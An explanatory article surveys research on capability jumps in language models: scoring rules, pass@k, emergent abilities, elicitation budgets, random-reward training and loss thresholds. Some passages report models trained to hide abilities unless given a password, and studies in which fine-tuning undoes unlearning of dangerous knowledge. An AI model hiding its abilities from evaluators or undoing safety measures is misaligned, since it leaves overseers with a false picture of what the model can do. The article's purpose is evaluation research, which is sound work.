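# Capability jumps that smooth continuous metrics fail to anticipate

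## What continuous metrics measure and what counts as an unforeseen jump

GPT-3, a family of language models that OpenAI trained in 2020, came in eight sizes, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network). Models with fewer than 6 billion parameters got three-digit additions right less than 1% of the time. The 13-billion-parameter model was right 8% of the time, and the 175-billion-parameter model 80%. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez et al., 2022) uses these figures to illustrate that as models get larger, their average performance over all kinds of text improves smoothly enough to predict, while performance on a particular task can stay near zero and then rise suddenly. The paper compares this to the weather, where a single day is harder to forecast than a season's average.

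Developers and safety evaluators want to know what the next system will be able to do before anyone releases it, but they can learn little from a score of zero on the current one. They can look for a finer measurement that starts to change earlier, though whether one exists depends on the task and on how the improvement comes about. Here, a *jump* is a large rise in complete success on a task between two measured systems, or between two stages in the training of one system. A jump is *unforeseen* with respect to some finer measurement if that measurement, taken on the earlier system, showed no rise.

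### The measurements

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. In pre-training, developers run the model on an enormous body of text and adjust it to give more probability to the tokens that actually come next. The *pre-training loss* is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the correct next token. A model that gives the correct token 50% has a loss of 0.69 on it, and one that gives it 90% has a loss of 0.11, so lower is better. As model size and training data increase, the loss falls along regular curves that researchers call scaling laws. The model that pre-training produces is called a *base model*. Post-training is what developers do to it afterwards, mainly fine-tuning (more training on selected examples) and reinforcement learning (training that rewards the model's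 successful attempts).

The loss is an average over all the text, and any one task is a tiny part of that text, so performance on one task can change a lot without visibly changing the average. Evaluators therefore test tasks directly. A *pass-fail score* counts only complete success, so a program that fails any of its tests earns nothing. A *continuous metric* can change by small amounts before the model fully solves anything. One common type is the *likelihood score*, the probability (usually as a logarithm) that the model assigns to a known correct answer. The evaluator supplies both the question and the answer, so the model doesn't have to produce the answer itself. The other common type is the *partial-credit score*, which records the share of steps, tests or milestones completed, or the number of correct digits in a sum.

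Evaluators can also refine a pass-fail score by letting the model try many times. *Pass@k* is the chance that at least one of k sampled attempts succeeds. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then all k fail with probability (1 − p)^k, and so

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

Chen, Tworek and colleagues used this measure in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) to test Codex, a version of GPT fine-tuned on code. They show three programming problems that Codex solves in a single attempt with probability 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005. For the third problem, the formula gives a 39% chance that at least one of 100 attempts is correct. Across all 164 problems in the test, Codex solved 28.8% with one attempt per problem and 70.2% with 100.

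The formula is easy to misuse. Because p is the success rate on one problem, evaluators have to compute pass@k for each problem and then average the results. If a model always solves one problem and never solves another, its pass@10 over the pair is 0.5, but putting its average success rate of 0.5 into the formula would give 0.999. Using a success rate measured on a few attempts is also a mistake. A problem with p = 0.005 has a 61% chance of showing no success in a hundred attempts, and the formula then returns zero for every k. Chen and colleagues avoid this bias by drawing n attempts, with n at least k, counting the c correct ones, and computing 1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. This is the share of all possible groups of k attempts that contain a success. The attempts must also be independent tries at the same problem. *Beyond Pass@k*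 (2026) criticises evaluations that apply the formula to the separate test cases of a single submission.

### A jump that comes from the scoring rule

Suppose a task has ten equally hard steps, and a model must get every one right. Five successive models have per-step success rates of 0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9. If the steps are independent, a model's chance of finishing the task is its per-step rate raised to the tenth power.

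| Success per step | Average steps right | Whole task right | Log-probability of all ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 0.1% | −6.9 |
| 0.6 | 6 | 0.6% | −5.1 |
| 0.7 | 7 | 2.8% | −3.6 |
| 0.8 | 8 | 10.7% | −2.2 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 34.9% | −1.1 |

An evaluator who gives each model one attempt at each of a hundred such tasks will most likely record zero for the first model (a 91% chance) and quite possibly for the second (55%). The pass-fail score then rises sharply, although each model improves on the last by the same amount. The partial-credit score rises by one step per model, and the log-probability climbs throughout, slightly faster at the start. Either metric would have shown improvement well before the pass-fail score moved.

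### The dispute over "emergent abilities"

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defines an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that extrapolating from the smaller models could not have predicted it. Most later work starts from this definition. Many of the paper's examples came from BIG-bench, a crowd-sourced collection of more than 200 tasks for language models. The BIG-bench researchers had themselves noticed that some sudden leaps disappeared under smoother metrics that gave partial credit, as Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025) recount in their survey, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*.

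In an appendix, Wei and colleagues tested whether small models were improving with scale even where their pass-fail scores stayed flat. They took six BIG-bench tasks on which LaMDA, a Google model family, showed a jump, and measured the loss on the correct answers, which is a likelihood score with the sign reversed. On all six tasks, the loss fell across models of up to 27 billion parameters whose pass-fail scores were close to chance, so those scores had hidden an improvement.

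The same appendix gives a reason for caution about treating that as early warning. On the three of the six tasks that were multiple-choice, the log-probabilities of the right and wrong answers moved together as models grew, and diverged only at about the scale where accuracy rose. Wei and colleagues attribute the shared movement to larger models producing less extreme probabilities in general. An evaluator tracking only the right answer would therefore have seen progress, while the gap between right and wrong answers, which determines the model's choice, showed little sign of it. The loss curves also didn't show at what model size a jump would come.

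A year later, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, turned the point about metrics into a general explanation. Their model is the same as the ten-step example, but with tokens instead of steps. If an answer has L tokens and each is right with probability p, accuracy is roughly p^L, though they concede that tokens are not independent. They tested the model on two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition with four GPT-3 models. Accuracy on the longer sums showed the familiar jump when they scored exact answers, but the same outputs improved gradually when they counted how many tokens would have to change to correct them. When they generated more test questions, they found that even the smallest model performed above chance.

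"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" examined the jumps that others had reported on BIG-bench. More than 92% of the hand-labelled jumps occurred under two of the benchmark's 39 preferred metrics, exact string match and multiple-choice grade, neither of which gives partial credit. On several tasks, LaMDA's jump disappeared under the Brier score, which adds up the squared gaps between the probabilities a model gives to the options and the true answer. The paper also produced jumps in image networks whose average error fell smoothly, by counting only the images that a network reproduced to within a fixed error.

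This shows that, with a model's outputs held fixed, the choice of scoring rule can create or remove a jump, and that it accounts for many of the published jumps, though not necessarily all of them. The paper's limitations section says that it does not rule out emergent abilities in language models and that some may really appear abruptly. Schaeffer went further than the paper supports in an interview with Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI, when he said that the mirage exists only because of the programmers' choice of metric.

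Berti and colleagues object that the finer metric, the count of wrong tokens, can fall without the model learning to add. For 4237 + 5487 = 9724, the answer 2724 is one token away from correct but wrong by 7,000. They also object to the statistical test for jumps in the BIG-bench analysis, which divides the range of scores across model sizes by the typical change from one size to the next and requires a result above 100. Models scoring 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% would get only 8.5. This is a fair complaint about the test, but the 92% figure is based on hand labels instead. Finally, they point out that Wei and colleagues still found jumps on some tasks with partial-credit scores. This objection is weaker than it looks, because those scores included BLEU and ROUGE, which compare the wording of an answer with a reference text. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo show in simulations that both can change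 sharply after a small change in the error rate per token. Better evidence comes from Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, who found jumps that remained under the Brier score and the probability of the correct choice.

The likelihood a model assigns to right answers can rise for a long time without showing when the model will start to answer correctly. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) follows multiple-choice scores through each stage of their calculation, using five model families and twelve benchmarks. On one science test, the log-probability of the right answer tracked training compute closely (a correlation above 0.75) for about 90% of the questions. Once the probabilities were rescaled to cover only the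 listed options, that held for about 40%, and converting to accuracy weakened the link further. Using the Brier score instead of accuracy did not restore the lost predictability. The link weakens because the later scores also depend on how much probability the model gives each wrong option. If a model gives the right one of four options a probability of 0.4, it answers correctly when the other 0.6 is spread evenly over the wrong options, but fails when it all sits on one of them.

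### Three ways to miss a jump

A jump is often unforeseen because nobody took the relevant measurement. The early graphs of GPT-3's arithmetic plotted only exact answers, so the gradual improvement in individual digits went unnoticed until someone rescored the outputs. In other cases nobody had tried the task. Ganguli and colleagues note that a language model accepts any input, so its makers may not learn of an ability until a user happens to ask for it. Such surprises result from gaps in testing and are weak evidence about how the ability developed.

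A jump may also be unforeseen because the evaluators measured too coarsely. If a model fails all n attempts at a task, its true success rate could still be as high as about 3/n at the usual 95% confidence, or 3% for 100 attempts. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023) addressed this in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* by sampling many more answers. Their method, PassUntil, samples answers to a question until one or two pass, up to a limit of about 100,000 tries, and divides passes by tries to get the success rate. In small models they found rates of around one in 100,000, which ordinary testing would record as zero and which rose steadily with model size. From models of up to 1.5 billion parameters, they predicted that a 2.4-billion-parameter model would succeed on 5.987% of attempts at the Codex programming problems, and they measured 5.990%. Their prediction was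 less accurate on Emoji Movie, a BIG-bench task of guessing films from emojis that Wei and colleagues had classed as emergent. They predicted 0.31% and measured 0.26%, a rate that would still look like failure on most tests.

More sampling does not always detect early progress. Hu and colleagues also tried eight tasks that require a model to pick up an unusual pattern from a few examples. On three of them, one or both of the smallest models never succeeded in 100,000 tries. The models may still have been improving, since a success rate of one in a million could also produce zero successes. On the other five, success was measurable early but then grew faster than their scaling law predicted. The ten-step mechanism does not explain this acceleration. They prove that if each step improves according to the law, the success of the whole chain falls behind the law as models grow. They suggest that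 several internal mechanisms compete and a faster-improving one takes over, but they call their check of this idea superficial. Evaluators would have had a warning on these five tasks, but a forecast based on it would have been too low.

The hard case is a jump before which a suitable continuous metric, measured with enough data, stayed flat. Candidates include the results of Du, Zeng and colleagues, and some networks that suddenly learn a general rule long after their training loss has settled. To show that a metric was flat, an evaluator needs a likelihood or partial-credit score precise enough to detect small changes, and a row of zeros is not enough. The score must also reflect what the task requires, which for a multiple-choice question includes the probability of the wrong options. Hu and colleagues observe that most tasks have many valid solutions. On such tasks, the probability of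 one reference solution can stay low while the model gets better at finding another.

People often mistake unmeasured and under-sampled jumps for jumps that continuous metrics fail to anticipate, because all three produce the same graph, in which a pass-fail score stays at zero and then rises. GPT-3's addition became the standard example because of such a graph. On four-digit sums, a harder version of the task, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo found that partial credit rose with model size and that every model they tested got some answers exactly right.

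## Latent and absent capabilities

Codex solved far more of its programming problems with a hundred attempts at each than with one. Whether Codex "can" solve the problems that make up the difference depends on how many attempts the evaluator allows. Similarly, a model that fails a plainly worded question may succeed after a better prompt, a few worked examples or a short round of fine-tuning. So we can only answer "can this model do X?" once we specify what help it gets. This matters for capability jumps because help that takes little compute can turn consistent failure into success without further pre-training.

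### Capability relative to a budget

Setting a budget makes the question testable. A model has a capability at budget B if some intervention that uses at most B raises its success rate on the task above a set level. *Elicitation* means finding such an intervention. A capability is *latent* if a stated, limited amount of elicitation brings it out without teaching the model the task, and *absent* if that amount does not. It is difficult to measure whether an intervention teaches the task, and one of the budgets below, a limit on outside information, is an attempt to do so.

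Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, give a formal version, which they call reachability. For a starting model θ and a set of permitted procedures A,

Reach_B(θ) = sup over A of E[J(A_B(θ))].

Here A_B(θ) is the model that procedure A produces within the budget, J is its score on the task, E averages over randomness in training, and "sup" is the highest value the permitted procedures can attain. Because of the average, a procedure that works in one run out of sixteen doesn't count as reliably producing the ability.

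One successful intervention proves that a model has a capability at a given budget, but failed interventions don't prove that it lacks the capability, since another might work. *Model tampering attacks enable more rigorous evaluations of LLM capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues) makes this point about safety tests, where the harmful behaviour that a set of prompts brings out is only a lower bound on the worst the model could do. Whether a capability counts as present also depends on the success rate required. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) sets two thresholds, a tiny one below which success counts as impossible and a higher one above which it counts as reliable, and treats the tasks in between as the frontier of what the model is learning.

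Evaluators can measure the effort allowed for eliciting a capability in sampled attempts, training examples, parameters changed or bits of outside information, but there is no fixed way to convert between these units. Suppose an organisation encodes words with one of 1,024 ciphers. A model can apply all of them but doesn't know which one the organisation uses, so it picks at random. The organisation also has a codebook, which the model has never seen, that replaces each of 1,000 words with one of 1,024 code words without any pattern. It also sets logic puzzles, each of which the model solves on 5% of attempts.

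| Task | One attempt | At least one success in 100 attempts | One attempt, after one worked example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cipher | 0.1% | 9% | nearly 100% |
| Codebook | 0.1% | 9% | 0.2% |
| Puzzles | 5% | 99.4% | 5% |

With the level at 50%, the cipher ability is latent at a budget of one example but absent at a budget of a hundred attempts. The reverse is true of the puzzle ability. The codebook ability is absent at both budgets. If words come up at random, the model needs about 700 examples to get half of them right and about 7,500 to see every word.

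Before any training, the model gets the cipher and the codebook each right about once in a thousand tries, and it assigns each correct answer a probability of 1/1,024, a loss of 10 bits. So neither the pass-fail score nor the likelihood score shows that one example will let the model solve the cipher but barely help it with the codebook.

Real models show similar mismatches. In *The Elicitation Game*, Hofstätter and colleagues (2025) trained models to hide abilities unless given a password, a method from *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024). Prompting alone brought out a hidden ability to answer multiple-choice questions, but only fine-tuning brought out a hidden ability to code. An evaluator who could use only prompts would have concluded that the models couldn't code.

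### What it means for a model to try

Without a limit on the budget, the definition above comes close to what Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, call the orthodox analysis. On this analysis, a model can do X if it reliably does X under at least one set of background conditions, such as a prompt and a sampling method. They suggest that most machine-learning practitioners use this idea, but they think it is too broad. If a prompt tells a model to output 57 whatever the question, and then asks for 23 + 34, the model will reliably give the right answer without doing any addition. Similarly, a person who has memorised which vases in a collection are forgeries may have no ability to detect forgeries.

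Their own analysis adds the condition that the model "tries" to do X, meaning that the best explanation of its output is that the output is directed at X. The term does not imply that the model has intentions. A model can do X if, in some set of background conditions, it reliably succeeds at X whenever it tries. They also propose a behavioural test for trying. If a model is trying to add, its answer should change when the evaluator changes the numbers, but not when the evaluator replaces "+" with "plus". Evaluators discard the outputs that fail this test and calculate the success rate on the rest.

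A benchmark score combines how often a model tries to do a task with how often it succeeds when it tries. Harding and Sharadin argue that training on human preferences usually makes a model try to write hate speech less often, without changing its chance of success when it does try. A low score after such training is therefore poor evidence that the model has lost the ability.

The main difficulty is a model that never tries. Suppose preference training worked so well that no prompt could make the model attempt hate speech. Intuitively, the training has removed the ability, yet "if it tried, it would succeed" may still be true. Harding and Sharadin mention a fix from the philosophical literature, which requires that some action practically available to the model would lead to success, and they suggest measuring availability by the probability the model gives to that action. Whether the model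 has the capability then becomes a question of degree, which a budget handles more directly. The model lacks the capability at any budget too small to make it try, and may have it at a larger one.

Their objection about the number 57 still applies to the budget definition. An intervention that supplies the answer may take very few attempts or very little computing time, so only a limit on information excludes it. Fine-tuning is also hard to fit into their account, because they identify a model by its parameters and architecture, so a fine-tuned model is strictly a different one. They nevertheless accept success after very little fine-tuning as indirect evidence about the original model, and suggest in a footnote that the computing power fine-tuning takes could measure how hard the capability is to elicit.

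### Measuring the cost of elicitation

In *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models*, Donoway and colleagues (2025) measured how many parameters need to be trained to elicit a latent capability. They trained small, randomly chosen sets of a model's parameters and compared the results with fine-tuning all of them. Training 10 to 100 parameters recovered up to 50% of the performance gap between the pre-trained model and the fully fine-tuned one, and training thousands to tens of thousands recovered 95%. An S-shaped logistic curve fitted the relationship between the number of parameters trained and the share of the gap recovered across different tasks, model sizes and model families, including models trained to reason at length.

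These counts are upper bounds, because a better choice of parameters might achieve the same result with fewer. If each parameter takes 16 bits, a hundred of them hold at most 1,600 bits, or 200 characters of plain text, so training can hardly have stored a whole skill in them. Ten thousand parameters can hold up to 20,000 characters, enough for training to have taught the model something. The result for half the gap is therefore better evidence of latent ability than the result for 95% of it.

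The budget needed also varies with the task, and performance can jump as the budget grows. *Predicting When Random Low-Dimensional Reparameterizations Train Neural Networks* (2026) describes experiments that adjusted networks through a limited number of random directions, each of which moves many parameters at once. An image network needed more directions to sort pictures into 100 classes than into 10, although the number of parameters was nearly the same. A very small pre-trained language model, fine-tuned to classify the sentiment of film reviews, improved sharply between two of the tested numbers of directions. An evaluator who stopped just below such a threshold would wrongly conclude that a slightly larger budget would achieve little. The paper warns against extending the result to large language models, because it covers only one small language model and one task.

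To measure the cost in bits, Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, imagine two people, Alice and Bob, with identical copies of a model and the same list of questions. Only Alice has the answers. She sends them one at a time in a code based on the model's current predictions, so an answer with probability 1/1,024 costs 10 bits and one the model already expects costs almost nothing. After each answer, both train their copies on it. The excess description length (EDL) is the total that Alice sends, minus what the final model would need for the same number of fresh examples:

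EDL = (sum of the losses on each training example just before the model trains on it) − n × (test loss of the final model),

where n is the number of training examples. For an ideal learner, the cipher costs 10 bits on the first example and nothing afterwards, so its EDL is 10 bits. Each new word in the codebook costs another 10 bits, for a total of 10,000 by the time the model has seen them all. If the answers were random, the final model would predict new ones no better than the original did, the two terms would cancel, and the EDL would be about zero however long the training lasted.

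Donoway, Joren and colleagues also use simple mathematical examples to show how the measure can be misleading. A model may lose many bits at the start because it doesn't know the required answer format, so they recommend scoring only the answer. When a task needs many separate pieces of knowledge, the EDL per example can rise as the model comes close to learning them all, a pattern they associate with teaching. The result depends on the training method, so evaluators have to keep the method fixed when they compare models.

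*Bits That Count* (2026) tests the idea on language models. In many cases a few bits from a single example unlocked a large share of the model's maximum performance, while teaching a model to a comparable level took orders of magnitude more information. The tasks included arithmetic, reading comprehension and science questions, and controlled experiments linked the difference to what the models had learned beforehand. An evaluator could use the number of bits needed as a warning that a likelihood score doesn't provide, but measuring it requires a trial round of fine-tuning. No natural cut-off in bits separates elicitation from teaching, either.

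### Training on random rewards

To tell eliciting a capability from teaching it, an evaluator can ask whether the intervention provides information about the task. Worked examples do, and so does ordinary reinforcement learning on mathematics, in which a model attempts each question several times, a checker marks the attempts, and training makes the correct ones more likely. If a coin toss replaces the checker, the rewards carry no information about which answers are right.

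In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Alibaba's specialised mathematics model, with different kinds of reward. Before this training, the model scored 49.4% on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. Rewarding correct answers raised its score by 29.1 percentage points, rewarding answers at random raised it by 21.4, and rewarding only answers that matched selected wrong answers raised it by 24.1. The random and wrong-answer rewards did little for most models outside the Qwen family and made some of them worse.

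Much of the gain came from the model writing Python code more often, which it already did in 65% of its answers before training, although it could not run the code. Answers with code were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for answers without it. Random rewards eventually raised the share of answers with code to 95.6%. When Shao and colleagues simply made each answer begin with a sentence announcing the use of Python, accuracy rose by 15 percentage points without any training. This supports the argument by Chandak, Goel and Prabhu, in an online critique of several such papers, that researchers should compare gains from reinforcement learning with gains from changing the prompt.

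Researchers disagree about why random rewards favour this habit. Shao and colleagues attribute it to clipping, a rule in their training method that limits how far an update can move the model's probabilities. The effects of random rewards cancel out on average, but clipping leaves a net push towards what the model already tends to do. When they turned clipping off, some runs improved and others got worse, by chance. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) finds instead that clipping under random rewards mainly changes how varied the model's outputs are.

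*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) attributes the gains to test answers that the model memorised in pre-training. Scores on AIME, an American mathematics competition, fit this explanation. Random rewards added 10.2 points on the 2024 edition, but on the 2025 edition, written after the model's training data ended, rewards other than the correct ones changed the score by between −0.4 and 4.5 points. But Qwen2.5-Math-7B also stayed accurate when the numbers in familiar problems changed, which it could not have done by recalling answers alone. Gains from uninformative rewards show that the reward did not teach the model the answers, but those gains may come from memory instead of reasoning. In a revised abstract from February 2026, Shao and colleagues themselves say such gains "do not reflect genuine capability improvements".

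Mao and colleagues used random rewards to test the starting model. They used successive versions of OLMo-2, an open model with 7 billion parameters, and newly generated arithmetic problems to avoid leaked answers. They first proved that coin-toss rewards carry no information about correctness. If the rewards and the decisions about when to stop and which run to keep are all independent of the checker, replacing the checker would not change the training.

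An early version of OLMo-2 gained less than one point on average, whether it was trained with correct or random rewards. By the end of the main phase of pre-training, correct rewards added 79.5 points to a score of 2.5%, while random rewards added 4.3. Shortly afterwards, during training on selected high-quality data, random rewards added an average of 26.8 points to a score of 13.5%. The effect of random rewards was unstable across twelve versions from that phase, with average changes ranging from −11.8 to +26.8 points and exceeding 10 points in only three versions.

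Two versions of OLMo both scored 3.5% at first, but their best runs with correct rewards reached 8.5% and 55%, so a low score alone doesn't show how much a model will improve with training. A weak response to random rewards also doesn't prove that a capability is absent. One model that responded weakly to random rewards gained 79.5 points with correct ones, though the correct rewards may have taught it part of what it gained.

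Choosing the best of several training runs can add information about the correct answers. Mao and colleagues trained the 13.5% version sixteen times with random rewards on a fixed set of answers from an earlier version. The best run reached 80.0%, but the average gain was 4.5 points, nearly all of it from that run. The other fifteen gained about 0.4 points on average. Identifying the best run requires the correct answers, and although choosing one run in sixteen supplies at most four bits, ten bits were enough to unlock the whole task in the cipher example. So the average, not the best run, is a fair measure of what training without correct answers achieves.

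Information can also enter through the prompt. Mao and colleagues replaced the training questions with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem and show the reasoning. The score in the best of 32 runs rose from 20.5% to 68.5%. When they removed the instruction as well, no run exceeded 23%. The instruction indicated which of the model's abilities to use, without giving any answers.

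### Unlearned and never learned

Developers sometimes try to remove dangerous knowledge from a finished model, which is called unlearning. If unlearning only hides the knowledge, a small amount of fine-tuning should bring it back. Che and colleagues tested leading methods with five attacks on the model's inputs and six that altered its weights or internal activity. Fine-tuning undid state-of-the-art unlearning within 16 weight updates. That is too little training to teach a large body of knowledge, so the models had probably kept most of the dangerous knowledge.

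In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) kept knowledge of dangerous biology out of their models from the start by removing documents that contained related terms from the training data. The models had 6.9 billion parameters and trained on 550 billion tokens. The stricter filter removed about 8% of the pre-training documents. The filtered models did poorly on a multiple-choice test of knowledge related to biological threats but showed no loss of other abilities. They also resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of relevant text, more than ten times as much as models with safeguards added after training.

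Step counts from the two papers are not directly comparable because the models and training setups differ. The comparison within *Deep Ignorance* is more reliable, since O'Brien and colleagues applied existing safeguards to a model of the same design trained on unfiltered data. An unlearned model and a filtered one can answer the same questions equally poorly, yet need very different amounts of training to answer them well. The 300 million tokens contained the kind of knowledge that the filter had removed, so any recovery from training on them would largely come from teaching the model that knowledge.

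The filtered models could still use the missing knowledge when someone supplied it in the prompt, for example through a search tool. Testing them with retrieved documents is therefore very different from testing them with only better-worded questions. None of the safeguards O'Brien and colleagues tested withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and gave it documents to consult.

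## Abilities that stay at chance until pre-training loss passes a threshold

Some abilities may appear only once a model's pre-training loss falls to a particular level, whatever the model's size. Until then, a developer testing for such an ability would see no progress, even as the loss fell steadily. Du, Zeng and colleagues at Tsinghua University and Zhipu AI proposed this account in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, and most later work on loss thresholds responds to it.

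### Performance plotted against loss

Du and colleagues trained more than 30 models from scratch with the same architecture, the same tokenizer (the program that cuts text into tokens) and the same mixture of English and Chinese text. The three main models had 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters and trained on 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens each. The team tested a saved copy of each about every 43 billion tokens. They also trained 28 smaller models on up to 500 billion tokens. They tested the models on 12 datasets, six in each language, and plotted the scores against pre-training loss instead of size or compute.

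On eight datasets, including TriviaQA (trivia questions), RACE (reading comprehension) and HellaSwag (choosing the most plausible continuation of a scene), scores improved from the start as the loss fell. On the other four, the models stayed at chance until the loss reached about 2.2. These were MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects; C-Eval, a similar exam in Chinese; GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems; and a Chinese translation of GSM8K. At a loss of 2.2, the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gives to the correct next token is about 11%. Once the loss fell below 2.2, scores climbed gradually. The threshold therefore marks the point where improvement starts, and a large jump appears only between models whose losses are some distance apart.

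Models of different sizes performed similarly when they had the same pre-training loss. On most tasks, they performed differently at the same training compute, so loss predicted performance better than compute did.

The evidence for the threshold itself is weaker. All 28 smaller models stayed close to chance on the four late tasks, so the figure of 2.2 rests on three training runs. Du and colleagues also examined LLaMA, a model family from Meta, and Pythia, a family of open research models. On other tasks, both showed nearly the same pattern of one curve for all sizes. The researchers could not test the threshold on either family, because the largest Pythia model never beat chance on MMLU or GSM8K and Meta had not released LLaMA's intermediate versions.

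### The check with continuous metrics

Du and colleagues rescored MMLU and C-Eval with two continuous metrics to test whether pass-fail scoring had produced the flat stretch. The probability of the correct choice began to rise only at the threshold. The Brier score improved earlier, which looks like the early warning expected from a smoother metric.

They argue that this early improvement involved no progress on the task. Suppose a model ignores the question and always gives the four options the probabilities q₁, q₂, q₃ and q₄. If each letter is correct equally often, its average Brier score is

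0.5 + q₁² + q₂² + q₃² + q₄².

A model that is always certain of A gets a Brier score of 1.5, while one that gives every option 25% gets 0.75, the best possible score without reading the question. Training that only stops a model from favouring one letter can therefore halve its score. On MMLU and C-Eval, the score did not fall below 0.75 until the loss passed the threshold.

Du and colleagues extend the argument to the BIG-bench tasks on which Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo had found no jumps in LaMDA's performance when they used Brier scores. Du and colleagues suspect that the earlier paper divided these scores by the number of options, which would put guessing at 0.25 for two options, 0.1875 for four and 0.16 for five. If so, only the largest model did better than guessing.

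However, a model with a Brier score above 0.75 may still distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Suppose a model has a bias that favours A over each other letter by 200 to 1, but it also always doubles the weight of the right answer. It picks A every time, so its accuracy is 25%. Its Brier score is about 1.46, and the average probability it gives the correct choice is 25.5%. All three results look like guessing, yet correcting for the bias would make every answer right.

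The check also leaves out half of the late tasks, the two versions of GSM8K, for which Du and colleagues report only the share of exactly correct final answers. A model can improve at each step of a long calculation and still score close to zero on that measure, as in the ten-step example, so the flat stretch on GSM8K is weaker evidence than the one on MMLU.

### From a loss threshold to a model size

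Du and colleagues define an ability as emergent if models with higher pre-training loss lack it and models with lower loss have it. Wei and colleagues defined emergence by model size instead, which fits poorly with cases such as LLaMA-13B, which beat the much larger GPT-3 on MMLU after training on more and better-filtered text.

If guessing counts as zero, performance at loss L is

- f(L), when L is below the threshold η;
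- 0, when L is at or above η.

The function f rises as the loss falls. For a fixed number of training tokens, the loss of a model with N parameters follows the scaling law

L(N) = L∞ + (N₀/N)^α,

where L∞ is the loss that would remain however large the model became, and N₀ and α are constants fitted to data. Setting L(N) equal to η gives the size at which the ability appears:

N* = N₀ × (η − L∞)^(−1/α).

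With invented values of L∞ = 1.7, α = 0.3, N₀ = one billion and a threshold of η = 2.2, the ability appears at 0.5^(−1/0.3) billion parameters, or about ten billion. A model with five billion parameters has a loss of 2.32 and performs at chance, while one with twenty billion has a loss of 2.11 and performs above chance. The result is sensitive to the threshold. With η = 2.15, the ability would appear at about 14 billion parameters, and with η = 2.25, at about 7 billion.

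A developer who knows the threshold can use the formula to predict which later model will cross it, provided the data and training method stay the same. But chance-level scores don't reveal where the threshold is, or whether one exists. In the example, a one-billion-parameter model with a loss of 2.7 scores the same as the five-billion-parameter model, although the larger model is far closer to the threshold. The formula also doesn't specify f, so it can't predict how good a model will become after crossing.

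One way around this is to fine-tune smaller models so that the ability appears earlier, then extrapolate from there. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) lists this approach among current forecasting methods.

### Progress that a flat score can hide

On MMLU, the ability that appears late may be answering in the required format. Evaluators usually show the model four options labelled A to D and ask for a letter. In the alternative "cloze" format, they show only the question and measure the probability the model assigns to the text of each answer. *OLMES* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024), which proposes a standard for testing language models, followed an open model with 7 billion parameters through its training. The model scored at chance on MMLU in the letter format until it had trained on about 400 billion tokens, but its cloze score was informative well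 before then. The letter format eventually gave the higher score because cloze scores levelled off.

The same thing happened across models on ARC-Challenge, a science test, where the weakest 8 of 15 models did little better than chance when answering with letters but clearly better on cloze questions. So the models already had some of the knowledge, and an evaluator could bring it out by changing the prompt, without any training. In such cases, a simple second test would have given warning of the jump, although it would not have shown when the model would learn to use the letters.

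Question format can't fully explain the results of Du and colleagues. Like MMLU, RACE is a multiple-choice exam with worked examples in the prompt, but its scores rose from the start. GSM8K improved late even though it isn't multiple choice. Du and colleagues suggest that the tasks that improved late are simply harder, since MMLU needs much broader knowledge than answering questions about a passage in the prompt.

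A rising probability on the right answer can be a false sign of progress, because the wrong answers may become more probable too, as they did for LaMDA. Du and colleagues make this objection to an earlier study by Xia and colleagues, which tracked only the right answers and found smooth improvement on nearly all BIG-bench tasks. In that study, the probabilities of the right and wrong answers diverged only late in training.

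Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues measured how the probabilities of right and wrong answers change together. Both tend to grow with training compute, but for a given probability on the right answer, the probability on the wrong ones can vary by many orders of magnitude. Averaging over many questions doesn't make accuracy easier to predict. Shifting probability from one wrong option to another may change the model's answer on one question but not on the next, so the shifts don't cancel out.

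Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues therefore suggest forecasting, for each question, the probability a model assigns to each wrong option. If the gap between the right answer and the most likely wrong one is narrowing, the two trends could show when the right answer will overtake it, giving warning of a threshold while accuracy is still at chance. They found enough regularity to make the idea worth trying, but leave open whether anyone can fit such trends accurately enough to extrapolate them.

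Average performance can also stay flat because models improve on some questions while getting worse on others. Wu and Lo (2024), whose work Berti and colleagues review, sorted MMLU questions into ten groups by difficulty. As models grew, performance on hard questions fell and then rose, while performance on easy questions rose, dipped and rose again. These changes roughly cancelled out for a while, and overall accuracy rose sharply once performance was improving on both. Wu and Lo fitted separate curves to the easy and hard questions, and their forecasts of the sharp rise were better than those from a single S-shaped curve. The method is less useful for a new task because they relied on past results to decide which questions were hard and where the sharp rise began.

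### A possible cause of thresholds

Du and colleagues show that some abilities appear when pre-training loss falls below a certain level, but they don't explain why. Berti and colleagues point out that the evidence is correlational, and they suspect that a common cause drives both the falling loss and the new abilities.

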